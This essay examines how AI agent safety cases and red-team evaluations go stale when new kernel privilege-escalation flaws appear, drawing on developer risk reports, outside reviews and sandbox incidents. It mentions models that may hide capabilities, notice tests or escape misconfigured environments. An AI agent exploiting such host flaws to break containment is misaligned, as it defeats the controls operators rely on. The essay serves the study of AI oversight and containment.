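A red team that tested a fully updated Red Hat server on 28 April 2026 could have accurately reported that it found no way to become root. Two days later, with the agent and the safeguards unchanged, the same server was vulnerable to a public exploit for Copy Fail, and Red Hat had not released a fix.

Developers recognise that evaluations go out of date, but they mostly consider changes in the model. Anthropic's risk report lists four limitations of its argument about misalignment: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may notice more often than expected that they are being tested, and some forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All four concern the models rather than changes in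 their surroundings, such as a newly disclosed flaw in the host's kernel.

AISI acknowledges that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A judgement about patching could become outdated in the same way. A 30-day delay that was tolerable when experts took weeks to write exploits may not be tolerable when a public model can write some of them in a day.

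A usable kernel flaw can become public between a report and its outside review. METR published its review on 20 October, roughly two months after the August report it assessed. If six such flaws become public each year, about the rate in Shehada and Qian's Android study, and they arrive independently, the chance of at least one appearing in any 60 days is 63%. Most machines would eventually get the fix, and many of the flaws would be irrelevant to Anthropic's systems. METR's conclusion is also fairly robust to a single new flaw, because it rests mainly on the models' general limits. A new flaw would more easily undermine a safety case that rested mainly on the sandbox.

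OpenAI is investing in automation that uses the company's own models to check continuously whether the isolation of tasks and networks withstands simulated attacks. This shortens how long anyone has to rely on an old result. Continuous testing can't detect a flaw before anyone knows of it, and it only helps if someone acts on what it finds.

Faster patching doesn't help during the period when a flaw is known but the fix isn't ready. After the July incident, OpenAI put strict controls on its infrastructure configuration while the vulnerabilities were being patched, and accepted that this would slow its research. A company whose revenue depends on a busy build server might find such a slowdown harder to accept.

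Every update also makes the deployed machine slightly different from the one evaluators tested, though the change is usually an improvement. A safety case that required an exact match with the tested machine would give operators a reason to postpone updates, when it should encourage them to update promptly.

### Who patches the machines where agents work

A developer can patch its own servers but can't restart a customer's, so the results of an evaluation on the developer's machines apply to the customer's only if the customer patches about as well. The incident accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI do not cover this.

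Anthropic's risk report separates internal from external use. For known misalignment and for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the company considers catastrophic harm from internal use likely to be mitigated, and such harm from external use only somewhat likely to be. It also thinks external use is less likely to lead to such harm in the first place. The lower confidence in mitigation for external use would make sense if customers control much of the environment, though other differences between internal and external use could also explain it.

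Responsibility can be unclear even in a test. In Anthropic's incidents, the company wrote the instructions and its partner Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, which was wrong because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew about the misconfiguration. The same division of labour could leave a host unpatched if each company assumed the other was patching it, much as unclear ownership delays patches in ordinary organisations.

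Anthropic has responded by treating the fixes as if they were its responsibility alone, and it plans more rigorous checks on the vendors it relies on. It also argues that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. That is a good rule for a company with well-run systems, but it doesn't set a patching deadline, and the remediation records show how much that standard can vary between organisations.

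Outside reviewers have even less access to the machines. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during publication. The review may therefore be independent in its judgement without verifying which kernel any host was running. METR expects different terms for future reviews, after Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators.

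Official guidance only partly fills the gap. AISI recommends that organisations get the security basics right and require Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme for basic security, throughout their supply chains. In the United States, CISA's 2026 directive lets federal agencies leave many unlisted flaws on internal machines unpatched until the next scheduled upgrade. An agency could comply fully and still run agents on hosts with months-old privilege escalation flaws.

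The developer's best reply is to rely on safeguards that come with the product, such as system prompts, automatic review of an agent's actions and classifiers that block dangerous requests. These can work the same way whether or not the customer's laptop is up to date. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Such safeguards make an agent less likely to try to exploit a flaw or to get permission to run the necessary commands. If they fail, the outcome depends on the state of the customer's machine, including when it was last restarted, which only the customer knows.
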